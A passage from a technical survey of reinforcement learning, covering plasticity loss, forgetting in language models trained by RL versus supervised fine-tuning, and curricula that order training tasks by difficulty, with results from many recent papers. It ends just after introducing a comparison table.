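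The researchers also tested the policies on a real arm with 50 targets. Their score combines position and orientation errors, with 0.1 for a perfect movement. The policy trained after a reset of σ averaged 0.045, and the others averaged between −0.013 and −0.009. The difference is statistically significant across targets, but the researchers tested only one trained policy per method, so the test gives little information about how much results vary between training runs. All the training was done in simulation, where the extra random movements after the reset could do no harm.

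Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to the environment instead, distorting the agent's observations in some runs and its actions in others. They trained Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) for a million steps on three simulated tasks: a walking humanoid, a running four-legged robot and a two-legged runner. To measure plasticity, they gave copies of the network small random changes to learn and recorded what fraction of the error the copies removed in a fixed number of updates. A network that reduced the error from 1 to 0.2 would score 0.8.

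Even mild observation noise severely impaired learning on the humanoid and four-legged tasks, while action noise had a noticeable effect only at higher levels. Noise also reduced plasticity on the four-legged task, where most runs that never did better than random behaviour had lost nearly all their plasticity. The pattern was weaker on the humanoid task. On the two-legged runner, the easiest task, noise instead left the networks more plastic on average, perhaps because it kept them from settling early on a simple behaviour.

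Resetting all the networks every 200,000 steps improved results on the two harder tasks. Averaged over the three tasks, resets did better than ordinary SAC at every level of noise, and their relative advantage grew with observation noise but not with action noise. Part of this growth may come from how the researchers scaled the scores. They divided by the range between a random agent and the best method at each noise level, so a gap of 100 points counts as 0.125 if the range is 800 and as 0.5 if noise has reduced it to 200. They chose this scaling because a given gap matters more when less reward is attainable, but a larger relative advantage doesn't necessarily mean a larger gap in points. Each setting also had only five runs, and at the highest level of observation noise, resets no longer helped on the humanoid task.

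The worst failures seem to have come from unstable value estimates. On the four-legged task with strong observation noise, ordinary SAC's value estimates diverged, and training never recovered. This fits Hussing and colleagues' explanation better than gradual overfitting to early data. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that stable value estimates matter more in noisy environments than avoiding such overfitting.

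### Restoring plasticity at a lower cost

Wu and colleagues try to keep a network plastic without resetting it. They show that after k episodes, the newest episode makes up only 1/k of the replay buffer, so its contribution to the gradient shrinks in the same proportion. It is 10% of the data after ten episodes but 0.01% after 10,000. Their method, sample weight decay, draws recent transitions more often. The weight of a transition is

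w = max(w_min, 1 − age/T)

where T sets how quickly the weight declines and w_min keeps old transitions from disappearing altogether.

Sampling recent data more often led to reported improvements of 13.7% to 30.1% over uniform sampling across several algorithms and simulated tasks. On a running humanoid, the gain was 30.1% when the agent made five updates per step, the most demanding setting tested. Reversing the weights to favor old data made performance worse than uniform sampling did, which supports the idea that the age of the data matters.

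The method could make forgetting worse, however, and the researchers did not test whether agents kept old skills. Suppose the buffer holds a million transitions, T is also a million and w_min is 0.1. The agent then draws the newest transitions about twice as often as with uniform sampling and the oldest about a fifth as often. Just before a single early catastrophe left the buffer, the agent would draw it about once in 158,000 batches, compared with once in 31,250 under uniform sampling. A designer could keep such examples in a separate buffer, as intrinsic fear does.

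*FIRE*, by Han, Park and colleagues (2026), tries to make resets less destructive. A common compromise, shrink and perturb, reduces all the weights and adds random noise, but the designer has to choose how far to go. Too small a change does little for plasticity, and too large a change erases useful knowledge. FIRE instead looks for the new weight matrix W̃ that

minimises ‖W̃ − W‖², subject to W̃ᵀW̃ = I

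Here W is the current matrix, ‖W̃ − W‖² is the sum of the squared changes to its entries, and I is the identity matrix. The condition evens out how strongly a layer passes on signals in different directions. If the layer multiplies signals by 3 in one direction and by 0.5 in another, the exact solution changes both factors to 1 and keeps the directions. Han and colleagues prove that moving towards this condition limits the curvature of the objective and helps keep units active. In practice they use five rounds of an approximation, which would bring the factors in this example to about 1 and 0.88. The approximation adds less than 1% to training time.

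When FIRE was applied once, halfway through training, to agents that reused their data heavily, it did better than shrink and perturb on all three Atari games tested, but it clearly surpassed a full reset only on Asterix. On three simulated humanoid tasks, shrink and perturb was competitive with FIRE. The evidence that FIRE avoids a sharp loss of skill comes from image recognition, where accuracy dropped sharply after full resets but only slightly, if at all, after FIRE. The method also assumes that the old data remain available, so it makes a reset less harmful but does not replace the replay buffer.

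### Combining methods

Meinert and colleagues argue that these problems need a combined solution. An agent can avoid forgetting by no longer learning, but it then gives up plasticity. It can also replay all its past experience or use a separate model for each task, but these methods require ever more storage, computation or network capacity. Meinert and colleagues therefore list ten properties that a continually learning agent should have. Besides stability and plasticity, these include fixed limits on resources, memory for distant events, and learning without being told when a task begins or ends.

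They know of no published test in which one agent showed all ten. The paper is an opinion piece, and most of its authors work at FractalBrain, a London company, so the list is better treated as a proposal than as a settled standard. But the methods in this section have complementary weaknesses. EWC protects old skills but makes new ones harder to learn, sample weight decay favors new data over old, and a reset depends on replay to recover what it erases.

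Combining methods does not always help. Wu and colleagues got their best result on the running humanoid by combining sample weight decay with shrink and perturb. Bordne and Biedenkapp combined resets with layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady scale. Each method alone did better than ordinary SAC on the harder tasks, but the combination did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise. Neither study tested whether its agents could still perform an earlier task, so neither shows which combinations preserve old skills as well as the ability to learn.

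## Forgetting when language models are trained by reinforcement

A language model already has many skills when reinforcement learning begins. It has learned facts and programming from its original training text, and later training has usually taught it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. In several recent experiments, models kept most of these skills after reinforcement learning and lost much more after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. The results from NetHack and the robot arms suggest that reinforcement learning should also cause a model to lose these skills, because a run on mathematics, for example, gives it no practice in most of them.

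### Equal gains, unequal losses

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls robots, to pick up a can in a simulator. In the SFT runs for mathematics and chemistry, the language model learned to imitate correct answers written by larger models. The reinforcement runs on the language tasks used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. None of these runs included a penalty for moving away from the base model, which is the model before the new training.

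A run that learns little also tends to forget little, so comparing one run of each method could be misleading. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method could reach. They measured the language model's old skills on six standard benchmarks, which cover common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. For the robot, the old skill was opening and closing drawers.

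With reinforcement learning, scores on the old skills hardly moved as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reached similar scores on the new tasks but lost old skills, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp loss. The trade-off looked the same when the researchers repeated the SFT runs on chemistry with larger models of 7 and 14 billion parameters.

### Distance from the base model

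Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict how much a model forgets. The best one they found was

average of KL(π₀ ‖ π) over prompts from the new task

where π₀ is the base model and π the trained one. Measuring it takes only prompts from the new task. That makes it practical, since nobody can list all the old skills of a language model.

The researchers lacked the resources for hundreds of reinforcement runs on language models, so they tested the idea on a small network that classified images. The network first learned to recognise items of clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. When shown a digit, it could answer with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct answers to a picture of a 4. The researchers then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. In one SFT version, every even digit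 was labelled 0 and every odd digit was labelled 1. The reinforcement version rewarded any correct answer.

A single curve related KL divergence to forgetting for both methods, with an R² of 0.96, meaning it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. KL divergence in the opposite direction gave an R² of 0.93. Measures of how far the weights had moved gave only 0.34 to 0.58, even when they counted changes to sensitive weights more heavily, as elastic weight consolidation does.

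In the language models, R² fell to 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. Noise could explain some of it, but with this R², other causes could also contribute.

### Why a model's own answers keep it close

Suppose any even digit counts as a correct answer to a picture of a 4, and the base network answers "4" half the time, "8" 20% of the time, "0" 10% of the time and odd digits the remaining 20%. Reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the network gives. If it removes the odd digits and scales up the rest in proportion, it gives 62.5% "4", 25% "8" and 12.5% "0". Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this is the fully correct policy closest to the base. Its KL divergence from the base is −log₂ 0.8, or 0.32 bits. SFT with the label 0 pushes the network towards always answering "0", which is equally correct but 3.3 bits away.

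They also prove that policy gradient training ends at the correct policy closest to the starting policy, but only for an idealised family of policies that neural networks do not in general belong to. The theorem measures closeness by the KL divergence of the new policy from the old, while their best predictor of forgetting uses the opposite direction. The theorem therefore explains a tendency to stay close to the starting policy but does not guarantee low forgetting in a real model.

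If closeness is what matters, SFT on the right labels should work as well as reinforcement learning. The researchers used SFT to train the small network on labels drawn from the rescaled distribution described above. It forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, presumably because these labels lead directly to the nearest solution, while reinforcement learning only approaches it. SFT on the answers of a reinforcement-trained network also matched that network's trade-off. The advantage thus came from which answers the network learned, and either method could teach them. For a language model, however, nobody can list every correct answer with its probability, so the ideal labels are available only in a toy task.

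In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) suggest how training on correct examples can damage performance on an earlier task. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" all answer the same question, but a teacher may always use one of them. In a simple classification model, they prove that copying such a preference can cause wrong answers on the earlier task, because the scores that favor one wording also affect the choice between right and wrong answers. Reinforcement learning gives every correct wording the same reward, and in their model it leaves the earlier task intact. The proof assumes the model starts with no preference among wordings, which is not true of any real language model.

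### What on-policy data contributes

Unlike SFT, GRPO learns from the model's own answers and lowers the probability of wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues checked whether the second difference explained the result. On the chemistry task, a version that learned only from its own correct answers retained old skills about as well as GRPO. SimPO, which learns from a fixed set of correct and incorrect answers, behaved like SFT.

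In *Retaining by Doing* (2026, first released in October 2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues ran a broader comparison on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each model learned to follow precise instructions (IFEval), answer general-knowledge questions (MMLU) or solve arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). The loss in the table is the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on tasks the model did not train on. A negative loss is an improvement.

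| Model | New task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

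SFT produced more learning in three of the six cases and more forgetting in all six. The worst collapse was on AlpacaEval, a conversation test that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. The Llama model won 41.6% of these comparisons before training, 42.0% after GRPO on Countdown and none after SFT on the same task. The lost ability may be recoverable, since Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little retraining revived forgotten behaviour.

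These GRPO runs included a KL penalty, but removing it made little difference except for Llama models trained on IFEval. The researchers also replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, an older policy gradient method without GRPO's advantage estimate. Forgetting stayed low in most cases, but REINFORCE also learned far less in some (7.5 points on Countdown with Llama, compared with 60.4 for GRPO), so part of its retention may reflect how little it learned. Still, the two tests together make on-policy data the most likely cause of the low forgetting. They are also evidence against a proposal by Lai and colleagues (2025) that a particular kind of advantage estimate was responsible.

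Generating new answers at every step takes a lot of compute, but generating them less often seems to be enough to limit forgetting. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data and trained it on the correct ones by SFT, it forgot little or nothing. Collecting the answers only once, from the base model, did not prevent forgetting.

That failure is surprising given the success of the ideal labels. Correct answers sampled from the base model also come from the closest correct policy, so SFT on them should cause very little forgetting. Yet Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points after learning MMLU this way, against 0.3 with GRPO. The likely reason is that the model never reached that policy. Its KL divergence from the base model was 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO. The parity task has ten possible labels, but a language model has countless possible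 answers, and the researchers sampled only five per prompt. A model that fits those five too closely moves away from the distribution they came from. Sampling new answers during training prevents this because the model never gets a fixed set to memorise.

### Where the later evidence disagrees

The main finding, that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, has held up fairly well, but the evidence for KL divergence as the explanation is weaker. Across all their runs on two smaller models, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting (an R² of about 0.27). Llama 3.2 1B moved further from the base model when it learned MMLU from the 70-billion-parameter teacher than when it imitated its own answers (48.4 against 39.3), but it lost fewer points (28.9 against 34.6).

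However, a single correlation across tasks can understate the link between KL and forgetting, because the scale of KL varies so much between tasks. With GRPO, Qwen 2.5 1.5B had a KL of 0.4 on MMLU and 34.9 on Countdown, but lost less than a point on both. Within each task, GRPO always had the smallest KL and the smallest loss. KL therefore distinguishes reinforcement learning from SFT, but it predicts poorly which of two SFT runs will forget more.

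Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report a case where even that separation failed. They trained the same Qwen model as Shenfeld and colleagues on science questions, and the version trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its old skills than the SFT version despite a larger KL divergence. They attribute this to its internal circuit, the set of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that produces a given behaviour. The base model's circuit had 297 of its 576 heads. After SFT, the new circuit still contained about 52% of those 297, compared with 68% after reinforcement learning. Random circuits of the same sizes would contain about 46% and 51%, so the overlap after SFT was only a little better than chance.

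The conflict with *RL's Razor* is smaller than it looks. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on the old tasks instead of the new one, and their reinforcement run started from the SFT model instead of the base model. They do not give the KL values, so readers cannot tell how large the difference was. The circuits they compared also answer chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, so the overlap is weak evidence about the circuits behind the old skills. Their result still weakens the general idea that a model's behavior must stay close to what it was for the model to keep its abilities, but it comes from one 3-billion-parameter model.

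Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They took models that answer questions about images and trained them on five tasks in a row: medical pictures, navigation, geometry, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets unfamiliar to the models, in case earlier studies had tested skills that were easy to keep. The table gives average accuracy over the five tasks for Qwen3-VL-4B.

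| Training | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 points |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 points |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 points |
| GSPO, a later relative of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 points |
| CPO, the new method | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 points |

The GRPO model ended at 15.3% on navigation, below the untrained model's 20.8%. It also lost older abilities, with its average over 11 general benchmarks falling from 59.5% to 53.1%. SFT caused a larger drop, to 44.9%.

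Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting than SFT, but the amount differed between the two sets of results, and the settings probably explain much of that difference. Shenfeld and colleagues trained on one task and tested abilities that the model had learned from enormous amounts of text. A skill learned in a single recent round of training may be more fragile, and small losses can add up over five rounds. Results from one new task therefore don't justify claiming that reinforcement learning causes almost no forgetting over a long series of tasks.

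There is a real disagreement about where to measure KL. Luo and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how the model's behaviour changes on the old tasks, and they prove a bound:

change in average reward on an old task ≤ B √(H·D / 2)

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on that old task. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, the bound guarantees a loss of no more than 10 points only if D is at most 0.00002 (in natural logarithms). If D is 0.002, the bound allows a complete loss. A small KL divergence on old tasks therefore guarantees retention, but a large one does not imply forgetting, which is consistent with the circuit study.

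By this argument, KL on the new task is a useful substitute only if the new task resembles the old ones, which would explain why it worked well in some experiments and poorly in others. Luo and colleagues also say that *RL's Razor* partly credits the KL penalty, but its reinforcement runs on language models and robots had no such penalty. From their own experiments, they report that the penalty limits learning without reliably improving retention across model sizes, yet in the 4B model it cut forgetting from 10.9 to 6.5 points and reduced new learning by less than a point.

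Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, show how much depends on what the training aims at. They treat a model's output as a mixture of old and new behaviour, with a share β for the old. SFT on new examples alone then has the loss

−log(1 − β) + a term that does not depend on β

if the two behaviours do not overlap. The first term is 2 bits at β = 0.75, 1 bit at β = 0.5 and zero at β = 0, so training removes the old behaviour even if the model already represents both perfectly. For reinforcement learning, they assume a target in which the old behaviour keeps a share α. The loss is then lowest at β = α, and the old behaviour survives.

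In this analysis, either reinforcement learning or SFT can preserve or remove old behaviour. Reinforcement learning would remove it if the target did not include it, and SFT keeps it if the data includes old examples. TTT-Discover, a recent method that trains a model largely on its own output, can still lose old behaviour if the model is too weakly constrained to stay close to the starting model. The analysis does not cover the common case in which training prompts never call for the model's other skills, as in a run on mathematics problems. The reward then neither protects nor penalises those skills, and any damage to them comes through shared weights.

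### What staying close rules out

The mathematics in *RL's Razor* implies that learning a new skill requires a minimum departure from the base model. If the base model succeeds on a prompt with probability p, the nearest policy that always succeeds is −log₂ p bits away. That distance is 1 bit if the base model succeeds half the time, about 10 bits if it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and about 20 bits if it succeeds once in a million. The skills that require the most exploration therefore also require the largest departure from the base model, whichever training method is used.

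A hard limit on KL therefore caps the success rate a model can reach. With a limit of 5 bits, a model that starts at one success in 1,000 can reach at most about 60% on that prompt. The ProRL runs described earlier got around such limits by periodically updating the reference model. This lets a model move far from the original in short stages, but it also weakens the constraint that keeps the two close.

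Chen and colleagues saw signs of this trade-off in a simulation with two bell curves, one for old behaviour and one for new. Their version of reinforcement learning moved the new curve into place and left the old one almost untouched. When they increased how far the new curve had to move, reinforcement learning began to lose old behaviour too. This may partly explain why Luo and colleagues found so much forgetting on unfamiliar tasks. But a large gain does not always require a large shift. Llama improved by 60 points on Countdown with no average loss, and going from 10% to complete success requires a shift of at least 3.3 bits.

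In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, then tested them on mathematics, coding, knowledge, planning and general skills. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. The researchers also gave the models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem.

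Trained models most often solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task that the base model almost never solved, Qwen's success rate rose both with one attempt (from 3.8% to 9.9%) and with 1,024 (from 34% to 51%). On a set of programming contests, adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training data reversed the direction of the change.

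Cheng and colleagues then compared how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after training, sampling 16 answers per question from each model. The average number of different approaches fell from 3.24 to 2.66 per question, the same kind of narrowing that accompanies entropy collapse. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach missing from the base model's 16. Those approaches may not have been new, because an approach that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

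They explain both effects by a change in which strategies the model prefers. Training makes the model favor strategies that worked on the training problems. Problems that need a different strategy become harder, which appears as forgetting if they belong to another subject and as lost coverage if they belong to the same one. If training instead favors a useful strategy that was rare before, the model solves problems it previously seemed unable to solve. The experiments compare different training data and base models, but they do not test the effect of keeping a model closer to its starting point or letting it move further away. They show that forgetting and wider coverage can occur in the same model, but do not measure how much forgetting accompanies a given gain in coverage.

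The CPO results suggest that forgetting can be reduced with little loss in learning new tasks. After each task, CPO identifies the weights that changed most and penalises further changes to them during later tasks. It learned new tasks almost as well as GSPO, at 69.7% against 70.1%, and ended more than 11 points higher. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave almost no benefit. A limit on the new task restricts the behaviour that training is meant to change, whereas CPO is designed to protect old behaviour and leaves the model freer to change elsewhere. However, Luo and colleagues measured accuracy, not whether the model found solutions that the base model lacked.

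### Whether safety training survives

Developers also need to know whether a model still refuses dangerous requests after it learns a new task. None of the six benchmarks in *RL's Razor* tests refusals or jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The nearest one, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Rojas Nunez and colleagues used the same benchmarks and list safety as a subject for future work.

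Chen and colleagues included two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, because earlier research had found that fine-tuning often erodes safety. But they report the results only as part of the average loss over five tests. The near-zero averages for GRPO are encouraging, since a 10-point fall on both safety tests would need gains of nearly 7 points on each of the other three to cancel it. Safety could still have declined by a smaller amount, though.

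The average is least reassuring for Llama 3.1 8B after GRPO on IFEval, where it fell by 3.4 points. That could mean a small decline on every test or a 17-point fall on just one. IFEval rewards a model for doing exactly what a prompt asks, so training on it could conceivably weaken refusals. Llama models on this task were also the exception in which the KL penalty mattered. Separate scores for the two safety tests would be needed to tell whether the decline came from fewer refusals.

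## Ordering tasks by difficulty

Practice on easier problems may help a model learn ones it almost never solves at first. A curriculum is a rule for choosing which tasks an agent trains on, and in what order. Bengio and colleagues named the idea in 2009. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports that experiments on starting small had already produced conflicting results in the 1990s. Recent results on language models also conflict.

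### Making tasks and carrying knowledge across

The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) divides a curriculum into three parts: making the tasks, ordering them, and transferring what the agent learns from one to the next.

A designer can make a maze easier by shrinking it, or a puzzle easier by using fewer pieces. For language models, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also describes curricula that change the starting point or the reward. R³ starts the model near the end of a worked solution and gradually moves the starting point back. Suppose a solution has five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. Starting from the beginning, it completes the whole solution in about one attempt in 400. Starting at the last step, it succeeds 30% of the time. If it reaches 90% on each step before the starting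 point moves back, its success rate never falls below about 20%. DELTA-Code changes the reward, first giving a program credit for each test it passes, then only for passing all of them.

The simplest way to carry knowledge from one task to the next is to keep training the same network. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) also uses reward shaping, which adds rewards based on what the agent learned earlier. It uses reinforcement learning to train a second agent, the teacher, to choose the order of tasks.

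The choice of tasks can matter far more than their order. In *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), agents trained on a designed curriculum always succeeded. With the shorter training budget, agents trained on random sequences of environments succeeded 10% of the time, and sorting the same sequences by complexity raised the success rate only to 13%.

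### What the ordering rules measure

A fixed easy-to-hard curriculum uses difficulty scores that the designer assigns before training, such as the number of moves in the shortest solution. These scores may not reflect how hard a task is for a particular model. *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems with five human-assigned levels. The model solved 86.0% of problems at level 1 and 52.7% at level 5. The correlation between level and success rate was −0.34, so level accounted for only about 12% of the variation. A fixed schedule also moves on to harder tasks whether or not the agent has learned anything.

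Self-paced learning, introduced in 2010, uses the learner's own results to decide when to add harder examples. In its original supervised form, an example enters training when its current loss is below a threshold that rises over time. In reinforcement learning, the return or success rate can replace the loss. Because this rule favors tasks the agent already does well, the agent keeps training on tasks it has mastered if the threshold is relaxed too slowly.

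Learning progress is the change in an agent's score on a task:

progress = |recent score − earlier score|

A task whose success rate rises from 20% to 35% scores 0.15, while mastered and impossible tasks both score zero. Because the rule ignores the sign of the change, a task that falls from 90% to 70% scores 0.2, which brings forgotten tasks back into training. However, noise can look like progress. If the agent's true success rate stays at 50% and each measurement uses 20 attempts, two measurements differ by about 13 points on average. The rule can also drop a task just before a breakthrough, because the success rate may stay at zero for a long time before it rises.

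Other rules use regret, the difference between the best return an agent could get on a task and the return it actually gets. Selecting tasks with low returns would include an impossible maze, but selecting tasks with high regret would not, because even the best agent fails the maze and so its regret is zero.

PAIRED, a 2020 method, estimates regret with two agents. A third network generates mazes, and both agents attempt each one. The generator's reward is

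estimated regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return

where the protagonist is the agent the designer wants to train. If the antagonist earns 0.8 and the protagonist 0.3, the generator earns 0.5. The estimate is too low if the antagonist also fails a solvable maze. Regret can also stay high when there is nothing to learn. If the goal is behind one of two identical doors, the generator can keep putting it behind the door that the protagonist tries last, while an antagonist that tries the doors in the other order wins every time.

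Prioritised level replay, from 2021, takes randomly generated levels and returns more often to those where the agent's value estimates were furthest from its actual results. It needs neither the second agent nor the generator. It also revisits levels it has not used for a long time, because the errors measured on them may be out of date. It can replay a level with random rewards too often, since the value estimates stay wrong however much the agent practises. An agent with a novelty bonus can get stuck watching a screen of static for a similar reason.

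### The case for intermediate difficulty

With pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If a model solves a problem with probability p and makes G independent attempts, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

With eight attempts per problem, the chance of a mixed group, with both successes and failures, is about 8% at a success rate of 0.01, 57% at 0.1 and 99% at 0.5. It then falls to 57% at 0.9 and 8% at 0.99. More attempts can make up for a low success rate, but many more are needed. At a success rate of 0.01, the model would need 84 attempts per problem to get mixed groups 57% of the time.

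At a success rate of p, the variance of a single pass-or-fail reward is p(1 − p), which is also highest at 0.5. With two attempts, the chance of mixed results is exactly twice this variance. With eight, that chance changes much less around 0.5. At a success rate of 0.2, the variance is 64% of its maximum, but 83% of groups of eight still have mixed results. Avoiding very easy and very hard problems therefore matters more than aiming for a success rate of exactly 0.5.

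A group of eight attempts with one success gives almost as much training signal as an evenly split group, because GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The absolute values of the eight advantages add up to 5.3 with one success and to 8 with four. Most of the signal lost on hard problems is lost in groups with no successes.

Shi and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer intermediate difficulty. They cite a lower bound of p(1 − p)/(2τ²) on the KL divergence between the starting policy and the best policy under a KL penalty, where τ sets the penalty's strength. They use the bound as an intuition and say that it doesn't prove learning is fastest at p = 0.5.

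A success rate near one half doesn't guarantee that a problem is useful. A model that guesses on a true-or-false question succeeds half the time, so its results have the highest possible variance even if it learns nothing except the answer to that question. A model that succeeds half the time at one skill may also not be ready for the next. Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, give the example of calculus, which requires a strong command of school mathematics. They tested Self-Evolve, a method that aims for a 50% success rate, against an equal mix of all difficulties. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved 33.1% of hard mathematics problems with Self-Evolve and 22.0% with the equal mix, but a small Qwen model solved about 18% of hard arithmetic puzzles with either method.

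### Recent curricula for language models

Shi and colleagues' method, AdaRFT, adjusts the difficulty of the problems to keep the success rate near 50%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B first attempts every problem 128 times, and the percentage of failures becomes the difficulty score. Each training batch then contains the 1,024 problems whose scores are closest to a target T, which starts at zero and changes after every batch:

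T ← T + 50 · tanh[2(R − 0.5)]

R is the share of answers that were correct, and tanh limits how far T can move at once. T rises by 19 points if the model gets 70% right and falls by 19 if it gets 30% right. In a test on one model, a target success rate of 0.5 worked better than 0.2 or 0.8.

Across two models and three training sets, AdaRFT's final accuracy was 0.7 to 3.9 points higher than PPO's. PPO needed 27% to 72% more steps to reach the accuracy that AdaRFT had partway through training. Each result comes from a single run, and the step counts exclude the initial difficulty scoring. Scoring 10,000 problems takes 1.28 million answers, while 100 training steps draw about 102,000 problems. The scoring may use more compute than it saves unless developers already have the scores or reuse them for several models. AdaRFT with difficulty ratings from GPT-4o, which take much less compute to produce,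 also beat plain PPO, but by a smaller margin.

*VCRL* (2025) measures difficulty during training instead. It selects problems whose groups of attempts have high reward variance and keeps them in a memory bank for reuse. A group with four successes out of eight has a variance of 0.25, while a group with one success has 0.11. The paper reports that VCRL had the best results of the methods it compared on five mathematics benchmarks.

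Parashar and colleagues developed E2H, a method that gradually shifts the sampling probabilities from easy problems to hard ones. They tested it on mathematics, the Countdown arithmetic puzzles and Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks. For one version of E2H, they tried three settings and reported the best for each task.

*From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (Jiang, Tang et al., 2026) introduces SCRL, a method that makes hard problems easier to learn from by adding intermediate questions. A language model turns each reference solution into four subproblems, the last of which is the original problem. In half of the responses in each group, the trained model answers all four subproblems and earns credit up to its first mistake, so a response that gets only the third one wrong earns credit for the first two. SCRL compares answers to each subproblem separately. In the other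 half, the model answers only the original problem, so that it also practises without the intermediate questions.

Suppose the model solves the original problem 1% of the time and the first subproblem 50% of the time. In groups of four attempts, only 4% of groups give a signal on the original problem, compared with 88% on the first subproblem.

| Work | Model | Test | Without curriculum | With curriculum |
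|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | average of 6 mathematics sets | 37.2% | 41.1% |
| Shi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | same 6 sets | 44.7% | 46.9% |
| Parashar and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | hard Countdown | 18.1% | 41.0% |
| Parashar and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | hard Countdown | 47.9% | 46.5% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | average of 7 mathematics sets | 30.9% | 35.0% |
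| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | same 7 sets | 36.4% | 38.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | same 7 sets | 15.7% | 16.4% |

The baseline is PPO for Shi and colleagues, whose rows come from a training set with evenly spread difficulty, and GRPO for the others.

SCRL's gain seems to come mostly from showing the model the subproblems, not from rewarding its answers to them. On five of the benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 40.3% with GRPO and 44.2% with SCRL. It scored 43.9% when it saw the subproblems but was rewarded only for the final answer. Training with GRPO on four times as many hard problems gave 41.2%, so extra data explains only part of the gain. SCRL's training responses were about 50% longer, so each step required more computation.

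### When random order does as well

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, found no consistent benefit from ordering tasks by difficulty. They trained six models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on arithmetic word problems and on logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. They could measure difficulty exactly by counting the reasoning steps or the characters. They trained the models on easier levels and tested them on harder ones.

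Mordig and colleagues compared easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed schedules, all with the same number of updates. None reliably beat uniform random sampling with GRPO, PPO or supervised fine-tuning. Before training, Llama-3.2-1B solved 3% of arithmetic problems with at least 11 steps. It solved 27% after GRPO with random order and 28% after GRPO with an easy-to-hard order. They note that ordering might still speed up learning, or matter more for larger models and less artificial tasks.

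In Shi and colleagues' experiments, a curriculum that steadily increased difficulty ended below plain PPO in four of six comparisons. So did filtering out problems that the model solved at most 10% or at least 90% of the time. Neither a fixed order nor a one-time selection reproduced AdaRFT's advantage, so if that advantage is real, it comes from adapting to the model.

That advantage did not appear in an independent comparison. In *VI-CuRL*, Cai and Sugiyama (2026) trained models with AdaRFT and VCRL over five random seeds each, using rewards from an answer checker. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics sets.

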